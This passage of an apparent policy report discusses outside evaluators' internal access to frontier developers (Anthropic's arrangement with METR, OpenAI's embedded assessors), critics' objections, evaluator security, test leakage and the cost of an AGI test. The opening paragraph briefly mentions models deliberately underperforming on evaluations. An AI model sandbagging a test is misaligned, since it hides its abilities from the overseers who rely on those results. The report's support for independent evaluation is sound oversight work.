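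Access to a model's internal workings could help show whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that such access has helped reveal this in open models, but that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed ones. It estimates that the work would take more than 20 business days. A company that wants to pass an AGI test has no reason to train its model to fail, so this access matters less for testing an AGI claim than for testing dangerous abilities.

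By late 2026, two developers had begun to give outsiders internal access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

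In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on their work.

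Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement supports part of this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's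 promise.

An AGI test depends less on access to internal messages than a safety investigation does, and more on who controls the evaluators. A company that approves the testers, the scope and the publication could block a test it expects its system to fail, so METR's right to challenge redactions in public is a better model than a rule requiring approval to publish. The announced programmes all deal with safety, and none sets out to test whether a system is AGI. But they show that a team of outsiders can work inside a frontier developer for months, which is the main practical requirement for such a test.

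### Security, leaks and cost

Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for querying public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If evaluators work on the developer's premises, they don't have to take confidential files away, but the developer might see their test tasks.

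Test leakage is less of a problem with a frozen system because its weights can't change. The second team can reuse the original tasks even if the developer has read them, provided that the system starts with an empty memory and the team confirms the checksums. The developer's next model would need new tasks because it could have trained on the old ones. The second team should keep the fresh tasks for the second round to itself until the day of the test.

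The main expense would be running the system. If both teams ran the 2,600 original tasks in both harnesses, and the second team also ran 2,600 fresh tasks in both, there would be 15,600 attempts. If each attempt cost about as much as one game in Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3, the total would be about $5.3 million. Paying a qualified worker $60 an hour for four hours on each of the 5,200 different tasks would add about $1.2 million. Writing and grading the tasks would cost extra, and long projects could cost far more to run than a game.

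These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a well-funded organization could afford the test. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and $6.5 million is about 9% of that. A university department probably couldn't pay for it alone. The company making the claim could contribute through an independent fund, as long as the money didn't depend on the verdict.
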